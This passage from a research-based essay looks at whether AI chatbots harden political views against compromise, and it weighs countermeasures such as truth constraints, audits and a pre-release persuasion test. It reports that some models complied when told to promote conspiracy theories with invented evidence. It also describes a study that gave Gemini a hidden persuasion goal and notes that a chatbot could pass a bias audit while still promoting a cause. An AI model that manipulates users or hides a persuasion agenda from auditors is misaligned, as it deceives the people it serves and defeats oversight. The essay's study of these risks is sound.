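Developers can also restrict the model instead of preparing the user. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. LLMs argued for or against conspiracy theories that the participants were unsure about. When GPT-4o argued for a theory, belief in it rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. When the researchers also told it to use only accurate information, belief rose by 4.6 points. The rise was smaller partly because the model sometimes argued against the theory instead.

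GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories even though the researchers had allowed it to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied.

A truth rule could stop a chatbot from inventing a plot by employers to starve their workers, which might make people feel threatened. It wouldn't stop the chatbot from saying that low pay violates human dignity, because a fact-checker can't show that claim is false. Costello and colleagues also found that the model could still raise belief in conspiracy theories by selecting true claims that seemed to support them.

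### Showing the trade-offs

Other proposals target steps between an AI message and political damage, but nobody appears to have tested whether they prevent sacralization. One is to have chatbots state drawbacks and trade-offs beside moral claims. A student who asked about the $20 minimum wage would read that workers may be unable to live decently on low pay, that some of them may lose their jobs if the minimum rises, and that a tax credit could make up part of the difference. This might keep the student's moral conviction from rising, or at least remind her that a compromise is possible.

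Presenting practical arguments alongside moral ones would probably have a small benefit, judging by the experiments on hiring software and the outcome-based chatbot that Lyu and colleagues built. But those experiments tested practical arguments alone, so the combination might work differently.

Advocates would lose little if the default of including trade-offs applied only to explanations. If it also applied to op-eds, a volunteer writing one would have to make her opponents' case in her own article. A chatbot that always listed the benefits of torture beside the objections would present torture as an open question, though many people have good reason to consider it settled. A campaign with its own copy of an open-weight model could instruct it to leave the trade-offs out.

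### Refusing to attack compromise or justify violence

A chatbot could refuse to justify political violence. This would do little to hinder legitimate advocates, though it might obstruct a historian who wanted to explain an armed revolt. The chatbot could also refuse to call compromise a betrayal, which might keep people willing to make trade-offs but would hinder legitimate advocates more. If a union leader promised never to accept less than $20 and then signed for $17, members could fairly call that a betrayal and want help saying so.

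A filter for calls to violence could also miss arguments like those Hendricks and colleagues tested, because an appeal to rights and fairness needn't mention violence.

Retraining an open-weight model could remove both refusals, but social networks could still rank the resulting posts without knowing who or what wrote them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of ranking with 1,256 American users of X. An LLM scored political posts for eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, including opposition to cooperation between the parties and support for partisan violence, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

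Moving the flagged posts down participants' feeds for a week made participants feel 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale. Showing other participants more of these posts made them feel 2.48 degrees colder. The study didn't measure willingness to compromise. A network that moved such posts down would also make some sincere political speech harder to find.

### Limiting mass production

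Limits on mass-producing tailored posts are meant to reduce their reach. Argyle and colleagues found that customized AI messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, so a ban on tailoring alone may achieve little, and campaigns would lose little by giving up tailoring. Limiting the number of posts would do more if repetition helps make positions sacred.

Such a limit would be hardest on small groups that can't afford writers. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, although traditional methods currently scale better.

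Someone with an open-weight model would not be bound by a developer's limit and could even train the model to be more persuasive. Such training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, the published version of the large study by Hackenburg and colleagues. Limits on how many accounts a person can run and how often they can post would be harder to avoid, because a campaign still has to reach readers.

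### Outside audits

Auditors could test whether a company's chatbot promotes a cause. Suppose the chatbot brings up the minimum wage in 1% of unrelated conversations. An auditor who held 300 unrelated conversations with it would have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Proving that the company intended it would take more evidence, such as the model's instructions and training records.

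The audit would have to check whether a chatbot discourages compromise, as well as whether it leans left or right. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a December 2025 Reuters report that the US would require companies selling AI to the federal government to measure its political bias. A chatbot could pass a test of political balance while telling campaigners that a $19 minimum wage is an insult and employers that any minimum wage is theft. Auditors could pose as people on each side and record how often the chatbot calls a demand non-negotiable or mentions a possible settlement.

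Audits could restrict advocates indirectly, because a developer that wanted a good score might make its chatbot refuse to write moral arguments. Auditors could reduce this risk by scoring the moral arguments the chatbot volunteers separately from those it writes on request. They can examine the published version of an open-weight model, but not a copy that someone has privately retrained.

### A test before release

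Developers could test for sacralization before releasing a model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for manipulation, which Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of promoting one policy, investment or health supplement over the alternative. Others read cards that favored one side. The researchers then checked whether participants would act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

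Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear, didn't consistently predict how much it influenced people. So developers can't rely only on counting suspicious phrases in transcripts. They also separately counted people who switched sides and people whose existing belief grew stronger. That distinction would help in studying supporters, but the study didn't measure willingness to trade.

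A test for sacralization could randomly assign people to read one of four texts of similar length:

- a moral argument for a $20 minimum wage, written by the model
- a practical argument for it, also written by the model
- a moral argument for it, written by a human campaigner
- a neutral text on another subject

Comparing the AI's moral argument with a human-written one would show whether AI authorship matters, and comparing it with a practical argument would show whether moral content matters. If the AI's moral argument hardened people's preferences more than the human's did, the developer would have reason to change the model.

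Most participants should already support a higher minimum wage but be willing to accept some trade, because they are probably the easiest people to turn into absolutists. They would complete three measures a week before reading, straight afterward and a month later:

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Sacredness | Whether the person rules out every trade, however great the benefit, and refuses real money to sign a statement against the position |
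| Compromise | How much real money the person offers an opponent in a bargaining game like the one Kodapanakkal and colleagues used |
| Attitudes to violence | Whether specific acts, such as threatening a politician who accepts $19, are ever justified |

The neutral group is essential because people's answers can change without any persuasion. In the Barcelona experiment, they changed even among men who had not been socially excluded.

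### How many participants?

A common target is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. For a difference of *d* SDs between two groups, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If *d* is 0.1, the formula gives about 1,570 people per group, or 6,280 for all four.

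In the experiment on disagreeing allies by Kim and colleagues, about 82% of participants returned after a month. To allow for this dropout rate, researchers would have to start with about 1,915 people per group, or 7,660 in total.

A sample of 1,570 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 0.1 SD on a scale, such as the amount offered in the bargaining game. It would not be enough to detect a small change in the share of absolutists, because a yes-or-no answer contains less information. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take about 3,840 people per group. With 1,570, the smallest reliably detectable rise would be from 10% to about 13%.

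The test would also miss an effect as weak as the 0.034 SD that Velez and colleagues reported for covert persuasion. Detecting an effect that small would take about 13,600 people per group by the same formula.

Asking the same questions before people read the texts reduces the number of participants needed, because researchers can then adjust for each person's starting view. If earlier and later answers on a scale correlate at 0.7, detecting a difference of 0.1 SD takes about 800 people per group instead of 1,570. Comparing the AI moral argument with each of the three other texts increases the number needed, because the 5% significance level has to be divided among three comparisons. Without the adjustment for earlier answers, this raises the number from 1,570 to about 2,090 per group.

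### Debriefing

An experiment that might make people more accepting of violence has to try to undo the change. Costello and colleagues followed each misleading conversation with another that corrected the false claims, and belief in the conspiracy theories fell below its starting level. But a moral argument may contain no false claim to correct, and explaining the bias afterward didn't reduce the effect on people who had used the biased writing assistant.

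A debriefing about the minimum wage could instead present the best opposing argument, describe deals that other supporters would accept and state plainly that the researchers don't endorse violence. DeepMind used a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz to make sure participants understood its debriefing. After the minimum-wage debriefing, researchers could ask the question about trades again to see whether it had worked.

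Debriefing is difficult to time because doing it straight after people read the text would spoil the measurement a month later. Researchers could reduce the risk by excluding people who already justify violence and stopping the study early if support for violence rises beyond a limit set in advance. They should also send the debriefing to everyone who drops out, which would be nearly 1,400 people at the dropout rate above.
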